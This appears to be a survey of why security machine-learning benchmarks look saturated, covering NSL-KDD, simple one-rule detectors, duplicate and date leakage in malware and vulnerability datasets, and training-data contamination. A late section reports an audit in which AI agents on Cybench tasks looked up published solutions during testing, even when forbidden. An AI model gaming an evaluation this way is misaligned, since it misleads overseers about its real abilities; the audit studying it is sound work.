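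Tavallaee and colleagues then measured how hard each record was to classify. They used seven common learning algorithms, including decision trees, a small neural network and Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method. They trained each algorithm with default settings on three random samples of 50,000 records, each about 1% of the training set. Each of the 21 resulting models labelled every record in the full dataset.

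All 21 classifiers were right on the same 97.97% of the training records and the same 86.64% of the test records. None of them could therefore score below 86.64% on the test set, and their scores could differ by at most about 13 points. Many researchers took their test data from the training set, so they could report about 98% accuracy with very simple methods.

The repeated records were probably not the main reason for the high scores, judging by Tavallaee and colleagues' own counts, although they present the repeats as one of the dataset's most important flaws. Among distinct records, all 21 models were still right on 93.80% of the training set and 83.41% of the test set. Removing the copies lowers the test-set figure by only about three percentage points.

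### NSL-KDD and its scores

To build a harder version, NSL-KDD, Tavallaee and colleagues removed the repeats and then thinned out the easy records. They grouped the distinct records by how many of the 21 models had labelled them correctly. The larger a group's share of the data, the smaller the fraction of it they kept. For the test set this worked out as follows:

| Models that were right | Distinct records | Kept in NSL-KDD | Share kept |
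|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 589 | 585 | 99.3% |
| 6–10 | 847 | 838 | 98.9% |
| 11–15 | 3,540 | 3,378 | 95.4% |
| 16–20 | 7,845 | 7,049 | 89.9% |
| All 21 | 64,468 | 10,694 | 16.6% |
| Total | 77,289 | 22,544 | 29.2% |

Records that every model got right fell from 83% of the distinct test records to 47%. A second test set, KDDTest-21, excludes them and has 11,850 records.

Sapre and colleagues later trained the same classifiers on both datasets. The task was to sort each connection into one of five classes, normal or one of the four attack categories:

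| Classifier | Accuracy on KDD Cup 99 | Accuracy on NSL-KDD |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 92.39% | 78.51% |
| Random forest | 92.21% | 74.41% |
| Naive Bayes | 89.94% | 61.08% |
| Average | 91.51% | 71.33% |

The average fell by 20 points, and the gap between the best and worst classifier widened from 2.5 points to 17.4, so NSL-KDD separates these three methods much better. However, some of the random forest's drop may reflect a smaller training sample. To save computing time, Sapre and colleagues trained it on only 0.1% of each training set, about 494 records from KDD Cup 99 and 126 from the much smaller NSL-KDD.

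Classifiers do worse on NSL-KDD than on KDD Cup 99, but that doesn't make NSL-KDD the better dataset. Tavallaee and colleagues chose its records so that ordinary classifiers would do worse, and they could have lowered the scores of a bad dataset in the same way. NSL-KDD also keeps KDD Cup 99's shortage of serious attacks, with 995 remote-to-local and 52 user-to-root records for training. On KDD Cup 99, a neural network reached 92.39% accuracy while recognising 2.5% of the remote-to-local attacks and 13% of the user-to-root attacks. On NSL-KDD, it recognised 0.73% of the remote-to-local attacks and none of the user-to-root attacks.

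Repeated records can also make a score misleadingly low. In their final comparison, Tavallaee and colleagues trained a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes, on part of NSL-KDD. It scored 65.01% on the original KDD test set, far below the other learners, because it misclassified one of the most frequent records. That record appears only once in NSL-KDD, so the mistake barely affects the score there, and the support vector machine was the only learner whose score improved.

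Published NSL-KDD scores vary so widely that it is hard to say whether the dataset is saturated. For random forests alone, *A Review of Various Datasets for Machine Learning Algorithm-Based Intrusion Detection System* (2025) lists accuracies from 73.784% to 99.67%. The choice of test data probably explains much of this range. The official test set contains types of attack missing from the training set, and Sapre and colleagues' random forest scored 74% on it. When researchers instead test on a held-out random part of the training data, the attack types are familiar and scores can be nearly perfect.

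New work still uses NSL-KDD. *Jev-IDS* (Severo, Quincozes and Dias, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 300 connections from the dataset. Jev's F1 score was 0.859 with one labelled example per category and 0.839 with two. These scores are well below the maximum of 1, but Jev had only a handful of examples, so they don't show that NSL-KDD is hard for a fully trained detector.

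Other researchers have become more cautious. *BARS* (2026), which tests ways of choosing features for intrusion detection, moves its NSL-KDD results to an appendix and bases no conclusions about methods on them. A dataset catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE advises using NSL-KDD "with reservations, if at all." *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls using one of the common intrusion benchmarks "a decision to be justified rather than a default." The University of New Brunswick, where NSL-KDD was made, says on its page that the dataset is currently unavailable.

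### Detectors that make one comparison

If most items are easy, a very simple detector should do well. D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2023), in *Castles Built on Sand*, tested this on 17 security datasets with One-Rule, a model that makes a single comparison. It picks one feature, such as the average packet size, finds the best cut-off in the training data and calls everything on one side malicious. D'hooge and colleagues built one such rule for every feature and then averaged the verdicts of all the rules that did better than guessing. They first removed duplicate records and, from several of the datasets, features already known to give the answer away. These are some of the results for the averaged rules:

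| Dataset | Items to detect | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, corrected version | Distributed denial-of-service attacks | 0.999 |
| USB-IDS-1, official split | Denial-of-service attacks | 0.997 |
| CIC-MalMem-2022 | Malware, from snapshots of a computer's memory | 0.996 |
| CIC-Evasive-PDFMal2022 | Malicious PDF files | 0.986 |
| CCCS-CIC-AndMal2020 | Android malware | 0.953 |
| NSL-KDD, official split | Intrusions | 0.929 |
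| UNSW-NB15, official split | Intrusions | 0.776 |
| CTU-13 | Traffic from hijacked computers | 0.5 |

On USB-IDS-1, a single comparison on one feature scored 0.999, so averaging was unnecessary. The averaged rules scored at least 0.95 in 13 of 26 tests (some datasets supplied several). D'hooge and colleagues argue that researchers cannot rank complex detectors on data where such a crude model does this well. Their argument holds for the datasets at the top of the table, but on UNSW-NB15 a better detector could still score much higher.

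NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15 are better tests, which D'hooge and colleagues attribute to the unfamiliar attacks in their official test sets. An official split isn't enough by itself, since USB-IDS-1 has one too and is still easy. The score of 0.5 on CTU-13 means the rules did no better than guessing. D'hooge and colleagues conclude that no method will do well on that dataset, since harmless and malicious traffic have nearly the same values on each of its nine features. That conclusion is too strong, because One-Rule looks at each feature separately, and two kinds of traffic can overlap on every feature and still differ in how the features combine.

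A single feature can be enough to classify traffic when its values vary too little within each class. If a dataset's makers stage a flood with one tool, on one network, with the same settings, the attack's packets all have about the same length. If ordinary traffic in the dataset rarely has that length, one cut-off separates the two. Other features often repeat the same information. The mean, maximum and spread of packet length all depend on how the tool generates packets, which is why 60 of the 77 features in the corrected CIC-IDS2017 gave useful rules against distributed denial of service.

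Merging several datasets brings in other tools and networks. When D'hooge and colleagues combined the distributed denial-of-service records from three related collections, the score of the averaged rules fell from 0.999 to 0.842. Part of this drop may have come from the loss of 20 features in the merged data, some of which had revealed the correct label.

*Simplicity Performs, But Should It?* (Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues, 2025) compared simple and complex models on eleven malware datasets. The simple models were One-Rule and AdaBoost, which combines many weak rules and gives extra weight to the items that earlier rules got wrong. The complex models included LightGBM, the method behind the EMBER baselines, and a deep neural network. The highest scores were above 99%, and the gap between simple and complex models was 5.6 points. As in the intrusion data, a few features with little variation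 accounted for most of the models' performance.

The gap that Bettaieb and colleagues call small may not be small when scores are near 100%. If a complex model scores 99% and a simple one 93.4%, the simple one makes more than six times as many mistakes. Because LightGBM is not deep learning, their evidence is stronger against the need for deep learning than against complex models in general. For Android malware, *Benchmarking Android Malware Detection* (2025) likewise found mixed results on whether deep learning beats traditional methods.

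The way researchers label malware can also make test items easier. Joyce and colleagues excluded a file from EMBER2024 if some antivirus products flagged it but fewer than five unrelated ones did. This makes the labels more reliable, but the excluded files probably include many that would also be hard for a detector to classify.

### Nine families or 2,358

How easy a dataset is also depends on the task researchers set with it. In 2015 Microsoft released more than 20,000 malware files for a public competition to sort them into nine families. *Microsoft Malware Classification Challenge* (Ronen, Radu and colleagues, 2018) gives the number of training files in each family. The largest, Kelihos version 3, has 2,942 of the 10,868 files, so a program that always guesses that family is right 27% of the time. Seven other families have between 398 and 2,478 files, and only Simda, with 42, is rare.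 The paper lists 33 papers that tested methods on these files but compares their topics rather than their scores, so it doesn't show how close the best methods came to a perfect score.

EMBER2024's family task has 2,358 possible answers, and the baseline got 67.97% of the files right. Some families had only ten training files, and Joyce and colleagues set aside one of the ten for validation. The test also includes 2,709 files from 75 families that are missing from the training set, so the baseline could not name them correctly.

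The family sizes are very uneven. Joyce and colleagues found 6,787 families in the whole dataset. Twelve account for 34% of the malicious files, while 3,124 have five files or fewer. The baseline's macro-average F1 score, which counts every family equally, is 0.44. Weighting each family by its number of files raises the score to 0.67, because the model does much better on the big families.

Accuracy hides failures on small families for the same reason that it hides failures on hard items. If a test had the same mix of files as Microsoft's training set, a classifier that recognised every family except Simda would have an accuracy of 99.6%, but its recall averaged over the nine families would be 88.9%. A benchmark can therefore look saturated by accuracy even when a classifier misses an entire family.

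The two tasks differ in more than the number of families. EMBER2024's test files are newer than its training files, and its baseline is untuned, so a better model could raise the 67.97%. Still, it is unsurprising that family scores are lower than detection scores on the same files, because a family classifier has to learn what distinguishes one malicious program from another and a detector does not need to.

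### Easy data or an easy problem?

A simple rule might do well because the problem really is easy. Sanna, Canavese and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility about their own results in *Exposing the Cracks*. They compared 30,304 malicious Linux programs for ARM processors with 65,112 harmless ones by counting how often each machine instruction appears. They trained simple classifiers on the older 75% of the programs and tested them on the rest. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on malicious and harmless programs) was about 78% using the count of a single instruction and about 98% using three counts.

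Sanna and colleagues write that either the public collections overrepresent certain kinds of malware or Linux malware really is this uniform. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Of the 19,043 malicious programs that their labelling tool could assign to a family, 96.5% belonged to Mirai or Gafgyt, two related networks of hijacked devices, and Mirai is also among the most widespread malware on internet-connected devices in the real world. But all the harmless programs came from the Linux distribution Debian, so the instruction counts may partly reflect how Debian builds its software.

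Evidence from Android research is mixed. *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* reimplements 18 detection studies from 2013 to 2023. On 124,000 apps, half of them malicious, the old approaches could still exceed 98% accuracy. If old methods still work on current apps, typical Android malware may be fairly easy to recognise.

Tegegn and Rubin (2026), in *The Illusion of Success*, report much less favourable results. They evaluated six leading Android detectors on apps from 2011 to 2023, training on two years and testing on the next two. On apps from the official Google Play store, F1 scores ranged from 65.1% to 93.5% depending on the period. The detectors use very different features, but they tended to do well or badly on the same periods, and each one beat the others on some measure in at least one period. This suggests that the choice of apps determines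 much of the score.

Tegegn and Rubin also built a deliberately naive classifier that uses only an app's package name, the identifier its developer gives it. It performed about as well as the leading detectors and sometimes better. A developer can choose almost any package name, and the name does not make an app harmful, so the classifier must have been relying on some accidental pattern in the data. Such a test takes little effort and provides good evidence that a dataset is easy for the wrong reasons. On its own, it cannot prove that detecting malware is hard, because the real signs of malware might be just as easy to learn.

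Fresh data gives stronger evidence. If a problem is easy, a simple rule should keep its score on data that other people collected on other networks or in other years. For network intrusions, a simple rule often does not keep its score, as Campos (2026) found when moving detectors between datasets in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*.

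Researchers can also look for cases that are known to be difficult in practice. The near-identical baseline scores on SOREL-20M and EMBER2024 suggest that most Windows malware is easy to detect with recent training data. But the baseline did much worse on EMBER2024's challenge set, and Joyce and colleagues conclude that malware detection is far from solved. Both findings can be true because the same problem can include easy and hard cases. In KDD Cup 99, for example, Smurf floods are easy to detect in any real network, but the neural network missed nearly all the remote-to-local attacks.

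## How does leakage raise scores?

A hard test item becomes easy if the model has already seen it or something close to it. Leakage is information that a model gets in training or testing but would not have in real use. It raises scores without a gain in skill, so a benchmark with enough of it can look saturated while its task remains unsolved. In malware and code datasets, the usual causes are copies of test items in the training data, training on data newer than the test, and clues to where each item came from. With language models, the training text may also include a benchmark's solutions, and an agent with internet access can look them up.

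### Copies of the same code

Most datasets of vulnerable code start from commits (recorded code changes) that fixed a known flaw. Researchers label the old version of each changed function as vulnerable and the new version as harmless. Programmers copy code between projects and often fix the same flaw in several places at once, so the same function can enter a dataset many times. If a random split puts one copy in the training set and another in the test set, the model can label the test copy correctly just by remembering the training copy.

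*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) measured how many vulnerable test functions also appeared in the training data of four popular datasets, ignoring differences in spacing. The share was 18.9% in CVEfixes, 12.7% in BigVul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in CodeXGLUE. DiverseVul had already been deduplicated, but by comparing hashes (short fingerprints of the exact text), which misses copies that differ by even one space.

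Ding and colleagues then built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions. They removed the copies, used the oldest 80% of the data for training and the newest 10% for testing, and tightened the labels. A function counts as vulnerable only if it was the only one its commit changed, or if the flaw's public description points to it. They tested several language models for code, including StarCoder2, which has 7 billion parameters:

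| StarCoder2 trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 96.20% | 68.26% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 97.09% | 3.09% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.02% | 18.05% |

Accuracy does not show the collapse, because only 695 of PrimeVul's 25,911 test functions are vulnerable. A program that never reports a flaw is right 97.3% of the time, slightly more often than StarCoder2.

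The results show, as Ding and colleagues conclude, that BigVul overstated how well these models detect vulnerabilities, but copies can explain only part of the drop in scores on PrimeVul. If StarCoder2 caught every copied function in BigVul's test set from memory and would otherwise have missed them all, the copies would add 12.7 points to its recall. Near-copies could add more. PrimeVul also has newer test functions and a smaller share of vulnerable ones, and the smaller share lowers F1 even if a detector's false-positive and false-negative rates stay the same.

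BigVul and PrimeVul also differ in label accuracy. Ding and colleagues cite a manual check in which only 25% of BigVul's "vulnerable" functions were vulnerable, compared with 86% to 92% in their own check of PrimeVul. *VulValidate* (2026) checked labels by running code. It corrected 43.39% of BigVul's labels and confirmed 92.22% of PrimeVul's. A model that learns BigVul's labelling mistakes can score well on BigVul, because the test set contains the same kinds of mistakes.

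*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) cleaned seven datasets and reduced 304,726 pairs of old and fixed functions to 100,745, but most of the removed pairs were not duplicates of other pairs. Of those removed, 177,842 were BigVul entries whose old and new versions were identical. These were probably BigVul's ordinary harmless functions, which no fix had changed, because BigVul has about 10,900 vulnerable functions and 10,632 of its pairs survived this step. Pairs that occurred more than once made up 7.47% of the total. Nearly all of them were in CVEfixes, where they made up 54% of the pairs.

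Li and colleagues also found that 69.8% of PrimeVul's vulnerabilities appear in DiverseVul, one of the datasets from which Ding and colleagues built it. Training on one and testing on the other is therefore not an independent test. For a test that is independent, they put together BenchVul, which shares no items with the training sets and has as many fixed functions as vulnerable ones. A model called UniXcoder that scored 0.776 on BigVul's own test data scored 0.519 on BenchVul, close to guessing. (BenchVul also has better labels and a different mix of flaws, so this fall has several causes as well.)

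Comparing exact text misses copies with renamed variables. Ouchebara and Dupont (2026), in *Beyond the Diff*, therefore count two functions as near-duplicates if they share at least 80% of their five-token sequences. When they split their own dataset, VulSpot, at random, 57% of the vulnerable C and C++ test functions had a near-duplicate in the training set. Keeping all functions from one commit on the same side of the split reduced this to 16%. They had to leave 4,517 functions out of the validation and test sets to reach zero. They also report that near-duplicates still cross PrimeVul's split by date. *Long-Range Indirect Control-Flow Prediction in Stripped Binaries via Dual Virtual Hubs* (2026) reports a 15.9% overlap in labelled functions even after a split by software package.

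The 57% does not translate directly into higher scores. For 50% of the test functions, the training set contained the fixed version of the same function, which has the opposite label. A model that reused the label of the most similar training item would get these wrong. To measure how much the copies help, researchers have to train models with and without them and compare the scores.

### What happens when the copies are gone

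Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, ran such a comparison on SecretBench, a dataset for finding passwords and access keys that programmers left in their code. The models judge each candidate partly by the 200 characters on either side of it. In 69.3% of the 97,479 samples, this surrounding code was identical to that of another sample. Soltaniani and Ghafari trained four models on a subset of 23,352 samples, 59% of them exact copies, and measured the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing:

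| Model | All samples | One copy of each kept | Tested only on samples with no near-duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT, fully retrained | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GraphCodeBERT, only a small add-on trained | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

With the copies included, all four models score fairly close to the ceiling, and the gap between the best and the worst is 0.08, compared with 0.25 on the samples with no near-duplicate. Leakage therefore hid most of the difference between the models, which a benchmark should measure. Part of the fall in the last column may have another cause, since code unlike anything else in the dataset may also be harder to judge.

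In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) ran a more tightly controlled experiment on a method that turns a program's bytes into a picture and trains an image classifier to name the malware family. Papers on the standard benchmarks report accuracies of 97% to 99%. Researchers usually remove duplicates by comparing hashes of whole files, but two Android apps that differ only in their signing certificate have different hashes and produce the same picture. MalNet-Tiny contains no repeated files, yet 14.9% of its test images are pixel-for-pixel identical to a training image.

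Larson and Leach audited ten benchmarks and retrained classifiers on the seven that were small enough to allow it. They compared a random split with one in which no test image had a copy or near-copy in the training set. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The shares of copied test images are for the published split where there is one.

| Benchmark | Test images with a copy or near-copy in training | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy without copies | Fall in points |
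|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg | 33% | 99.61% | 99.11% | 0.49 (not significant) |
| Dumpware10 | 14.6% | 97.98% | 96.69% | 1.30 (not significant) |
| AndroDex | 44.3% | 96.31% | 92.66% | 3.65 |
| Virus-MNIST | not measured | 92.30% | 87.05% | 5.25 |
| MaleVis | 50.6% | 96.40% | 90.28% | 6.12 |
| MalNet-Tiny | 36.2% | 78.73% | 70.28% | 8.44 |
| MOTIF | not measured | 63.43% | 52.91% | 10.52 |

Removing duplicates also shrinks the training set, which could lower accuracy by itself. To check, Larson and Leach put duplicates back into the training set, except for those that resembled a test image. On all five benchmarks where accuracy had dropped, it stayed within 1.3 points of its level without duplicates. The drop must therefore come from test images that had duplicates in the training set.

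A third of Malimg's test images have a near-copy in the training set, but the classifier does almost as well without them. Larson and Leach group Malimg with the benchmarks that have little or no leakage, which doesn't fit their own count. The copies probably add little because Malimg is easy, and a copy can only raise the score on an item the model would otherwise get wrong. MOTIF's score, by contrast, is far below the maximum and is the most inflated of the seven benchmarks.

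MOTIF also shows that the format of the data can create near-duplicates. Larson and Leach represented the same programs as pictures and as the kind of numerical features that EMBER uses. Near-duplicates made up 19.7% of the pictures but only 2.2% of the numerical descriptions, and removing the numerical near-duplicates did not lower accuracy.

### Training on the future

A random split mixes dates as well as copies. A detector may train on malware from December and then face malware from the previous March, although a real detector only ever meets programs newer than its training data. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, proposed three conditions for a realistic test:

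1. Every training item is older than every test item.
2. The harmless and malicious items in each test period come from the same period.
3. The share of malware in the test set is close to the share in real use. For Android apps, Pendlebury and colleagues settled on 10%, from estimates between 6% and 18.8%.

The second condition matters because old malware and new harmless apps use different versions of Android's functions, so a detector could separate them by age without learning to recognize malicious behavior.

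Pendlebury and colleagues tested two well-known Android detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. DREBIN looks at a long list of simple features in an app's code, and MaMaDroid at the order in which the app calls Android's functions. The table shows their F1 scores when malware made up 10% of both the training and the test set, and when it made up 90%:

| How the data were split | DREBIN, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | DREBIN, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
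|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dates mixed | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

At a realistic share of malware, putting the data in date order reduces DREBIN's score by more than a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half. At 90% malware, date order seems to make little difference, and both detectors score about the same as a program that flags every app. Such a program would have a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 0.95, compared with DREBIN's 0.94 and MaMaDroid's 0.96 in the last row. The MaMaDroid paper's headline score of up to 0.99 came from a test with 86% malware.

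The conditions also changed which detector came out best. Going by the scores in the original papers, MaMaDroid was ahead of DREBIN and a third detector based on deep learning. With a realistic share of malware but mixed dates, DREBIN and the deep-learning detector were about level. To compare them under all three conditions, Pendlebury and colleagues calculated the F1 score f for each month of the test period and took the area under that curve, scaled so that a perfect detector scores 1:

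AUT = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ (fₖ + fₖ₊₁)/2, summed over months k = 1 to N − 1

Over 24 months, the deep-learning detector scored 0.64, DREBIN 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. DREBIN was the better choice for the first few months, so the best choice depends on how often the user can retrain. Even with retraining, classifiers may remain inconsistent over time, according to the extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024).

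Date leakage matters because of concept drift, the change over time in what malicious and harmless data look like. Training on future examples gives a model an advantage because new malware families keep appearing, and a random split usually puts at least one member of each into the training set. In Larson and Leach's MOTIF experiments, splitting by date reduced the share of test images with a near-copy in training from about 18% to 2.3%, and accuracy fell from 45% to 21%. Both the loss of near-copies and the arrival of new malware contributed to that fall, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

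Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning (In) Security*, point out that the DREBIN dataset, released with the detector, does not record when its malicious apps first appeared. Without those dates, researchers cannot put the apps in chronological order, so anyone who uses the dataset is exposed to this kind of leakage.

### Clues to the source of the data

Suppose a researcher takes all of a dataset's harmless files from fresh Windows installations and all of its malware from an online collection. Microsoft made most of the harmless files, so a detector can score very well by recognising how Microsoft builds its programs. On a real computer, it might flag harmless software from other companies.

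Arp, Quiring and colleagues measured a similar effect with Android apps in their 2022 conference paper *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. Many researchers take their data from AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps from 18 sources. About 80% of these apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of those that at least ten antivirus products flag come from Chinese app markets. A researcher who samples AndroZoo without checking where the apps come from will therefore get harmless apps mostly from Google Play and malicious apps mostly from Chinese markets.

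Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. In the first, the 1,000 malicious apps came from two Chinese markets, and in the second they also came from Google Play. They trained a simple classifier on each, using the features of two published detectors:

| Measure | DREBIN, Chinese malware | DREBIN, Google Play malware | OPSEQS, Chinese malware | OPSEQS, Google Play malware |
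|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |

With DREBIN's features, the classifier missed 3.6% of the malware in the first dataset and 15.4% in the second. Accuracy barely changed because most of the apps are harmless. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address play.google.com, which reflects where an app came from, not what it does. The Google Play malware in the second dataset may also be harder to detect because it had to get past Google's checks, so the shortcut may not explain the whole difference.

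A model that uses a shortcut may still be able to do the task without it. Arp and colleagues tested two methods for identifying who wrote a piece of code, using 1,632 files by 204 contestants in a programming competition. Many contestants paste the same personal template into every file, including parts they never use. When Arp and colleagues removed the unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained, average accuracy was 6% to 7% below the original. The methods had relied heavily on the templates, but after retraining they recovered most of the lost accuracy from real evidence of style.

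### Thirty papers from leading conferences

To see how common such mistakes are, Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers that used machine learning prominently, from ten years of the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped to settle disputes. They looked for ten pitfalls:

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers where it was clearly present |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | 18 |
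| Data snooping | Training uses information that is not available in practice | 17 |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody discusses the system's limits outside the laboratory | 14 |
| Inappropriate measures | The score ignores, for example, the cost of false alarms | 10 |
| Spurious correlations | Clues unrelated to security separate the classes | 6 |
| Inappropriate baseline | The paper lacks a proper comparison with other methods | 6 |
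| Inappropriate threat model | The paper ignores attacks on the detector itself | 5 |
| Label inaccuracy | Some of the labels are wrong or unstable | 3 |
| Biased parameters | Researchers adjust settings on the test data | 3 |
| Base rate fallacy | Readers get a false impression because attacks are rare | 3 |

Data snooping, spurious correlations and biased parameters are forms of leakage. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers reviewed, and data snooping in 73%. Every paper had at least three pitfalls.

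The review probably undercounts leakage, because the reviewers recorded a pitfall only if it was clear from the paper or its published code and data. Many papers don't describe how the researchers split the data or what the model relied on. The reviewers also picked the papers as representative examples rather than at random, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. They contacted 135 authors, and the 49 who replied agreed with the findings in 63% of cases on average. The review does not show how far each paper's scores would fall without the mistakes, because Arp and colleagues measured that only in the four areas where they repeated experiments.

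### Solutions in a model's training data

Language models learn from huge amounts of public text, which may include a benchmark's tasks and their solutions. This form of leakage is called contamination. Capture-the-flag tasks are especially exposed because players often publish explanations of their solutions, and public databases describe known software flaws in detail. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical benchmark from 2024. By 2026, developers have fixed most of its flaws and others have written about them online, so a newly trained model scores higher only because it has memorized the fixes.

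Abdelnabi and colleagues also suspect that models can gain from learning a benchmark's format, even if they never see its tasks. They report no measurements of either effect. One way to detect contamination is to put a unique random string, called a canary, in a benchmark's files and later check whether a model can reproduce it. If it can, the files were in the training data, but the test doesn't show how much they raised the model's score. Comparing scores on old and new tasks gives only a rough estimate of that gain. GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on the version of ExploitBench rebuilt from recent flaws, which is consistent with contamination, but those flaws may also be harder to exploit.

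### Looking up answers during the test

An agent with internet access does not need to remember a solution if it can find one during the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, July 2026) audited this behavior by giving 22 models from seven companies the 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks under three conditions, for a total of 1,518 runs. The instructions did not mention cheating in one condition, forbade it in another, and in the third both forbade it and threatened automatic failure. A language model and a pattern-matching program checked the record of every run, and a person reviewed the cases they could not settle.

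| Instructions | Successful runs | Of these, with cheating | Pass rate | Honestly solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Cheating forbidden | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Strict ban | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 36.6% | 34.4% |

The second row covers 21 models because one model's run in that condition was invalid. Without a ban, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once, and models tried to cheat in 33.0% of runs.

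Earlier audits of Cybench found far less cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues cite one by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, which found cheating in about 0.3% of logs, and another, called Meerkat, which found it in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. The right comparison for Meerkat's figure is the 37.1%, which is also a share of successful runs, while CAISI's figure is closer in kind to the 33.0%.

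Kouremetis and colleagues give three reasons for the gap: they count failed attempts, they use a broader definition of cheating, and they ran a condition with no ban, whereas other evaluations may discourage cheating by default. Failed attempts cannot explain the gap with Meerkat, because the 37.1% covers only successful runs. The broader definition could explain part of it, because it includes searches for a task's published solution even when the researchers cannot confirm that the model found one. Some "cheated" successes may therefore have been the model's own work. The instructions probably matter more, since a strict ban brought the share down to 5.9%, not far from Meerkat's 3.4%. Settling the question would require applying both definitions to the same runs.

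The 41.5% pass rate is too high a measure of what the models can do, but the audit's 26.1% is too low, because a model that looks up an answer might have been able to work it out. When Kouremetis and colleagues forbade cheating, the models honestly solved about 35% of tasks, so the pass rate overstated their ability by roughly 6 points rather than 15. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks without the ban, only 8 of them honestly, and solved 20 honestly with it. GPT-5.4 went from 2 honest solutions to 9. The claim that cheating inflated scores up to fivefold comes from GPT-5.4's runs without the ban, and it is true of those runs but not of the model's ability. Each model tried each task only once per condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can change a model's total by about four tasks.

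These results leave some doubt about the near-perfect Cybench scores. Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored about 100% in Anthropic's tests, solved 17 of the 23 tasks without cheating under the strict ban. That does not disprove the higher score, since the model had only one attempt and each run was limited to 30 minutes. But Kouremetis and colleagues found that none of the four companies in their study that evaluate hacking skill (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) reported checking those results for cheating. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published scores how many tasks a model solved by itself.

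## Why does a near-perfect score fail on other data?

A test without leakage measures only how well a detector handles new items from the same source as its training data, not how it would do on another company's computers, on another network or two years later. Researchers usually collect a dataset in one way, from one place and over a limited period, which gives it a narrow distribution. They then divide it into a training set and a test set, so anything missing from one is missing from the other. If nobody in the recorded office makes video calls, a detector may treat every video call as an attack and still get a perfect score.

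### Sandbox recordings and users' machines

Behavioural malware detectors classify a program by what it does when it runs, such as which files it creates and which processes it starts. Researchers usually train and test these detectors on recordings from a sandbox, an isolated computer for running suspicious programs. On a user's machine there is no time to run the program in a sandbox first, so the detector has to work from the program's behaviour there.

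Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, compared the two settings. They had recordings from two commercial sandboxes and from the Windows computers of an antivirus company's customers in more than 100 countries. The customers' recordings, from the first seven months of 2018, covered about 900 malicious and 25,000 harmless programs. Every training program first appeared before 1 April 2018 and every test program after that date, so the detectors had neither copies of test programs nor data from the future. These are the results for the best of three published designs, at one false alarm per 100 harmless programs:

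| Trained on | Tested on | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox 1 | Sandbox 1 | 95.0% |
| Sandbox 1 | Sandbox 2 | 70.4% |
| Sandbox 1 | Users' machines | 16.7% |
| Users' machines | Users' machines | 49.5% |

Kaya and colleagues then tried to improve the detectors by training them to treat two recordings of the same program alike and by using graded labels for programs on which antivirus products disagreed. This raised the last figure to 51.8%. The sandbox-trained detector reached only 21.6%, with a training set adjusted to contain more of the malware families found on users' machines. Nearly all of the improvement from 17% to 52% therefore came from training on users' recordings. Even these figures may be too high, because Kaya and colleagues had so few malicious programs that they used the test data to choose the models' settings.

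Kaya and colleagues say one cause of the gap is that behavioural detectors in real products get harder files, because blocklists and other quick checks handle the obvious cases before a program runs. Malware that fits no known family made up 24% of the malicious programs on users' machines, but only 5% of those in the sandbox test set. When they gave the sandbox test set the same mix of families as the users' machines, the catch rate fell from 93.2% to 63.2%, even though the detector was still working in its own sandbox. The harmless programs that get past the quick checks are also difficult. Many were updates to Windows Defender, which change sensitive parts of the system much as malware does.

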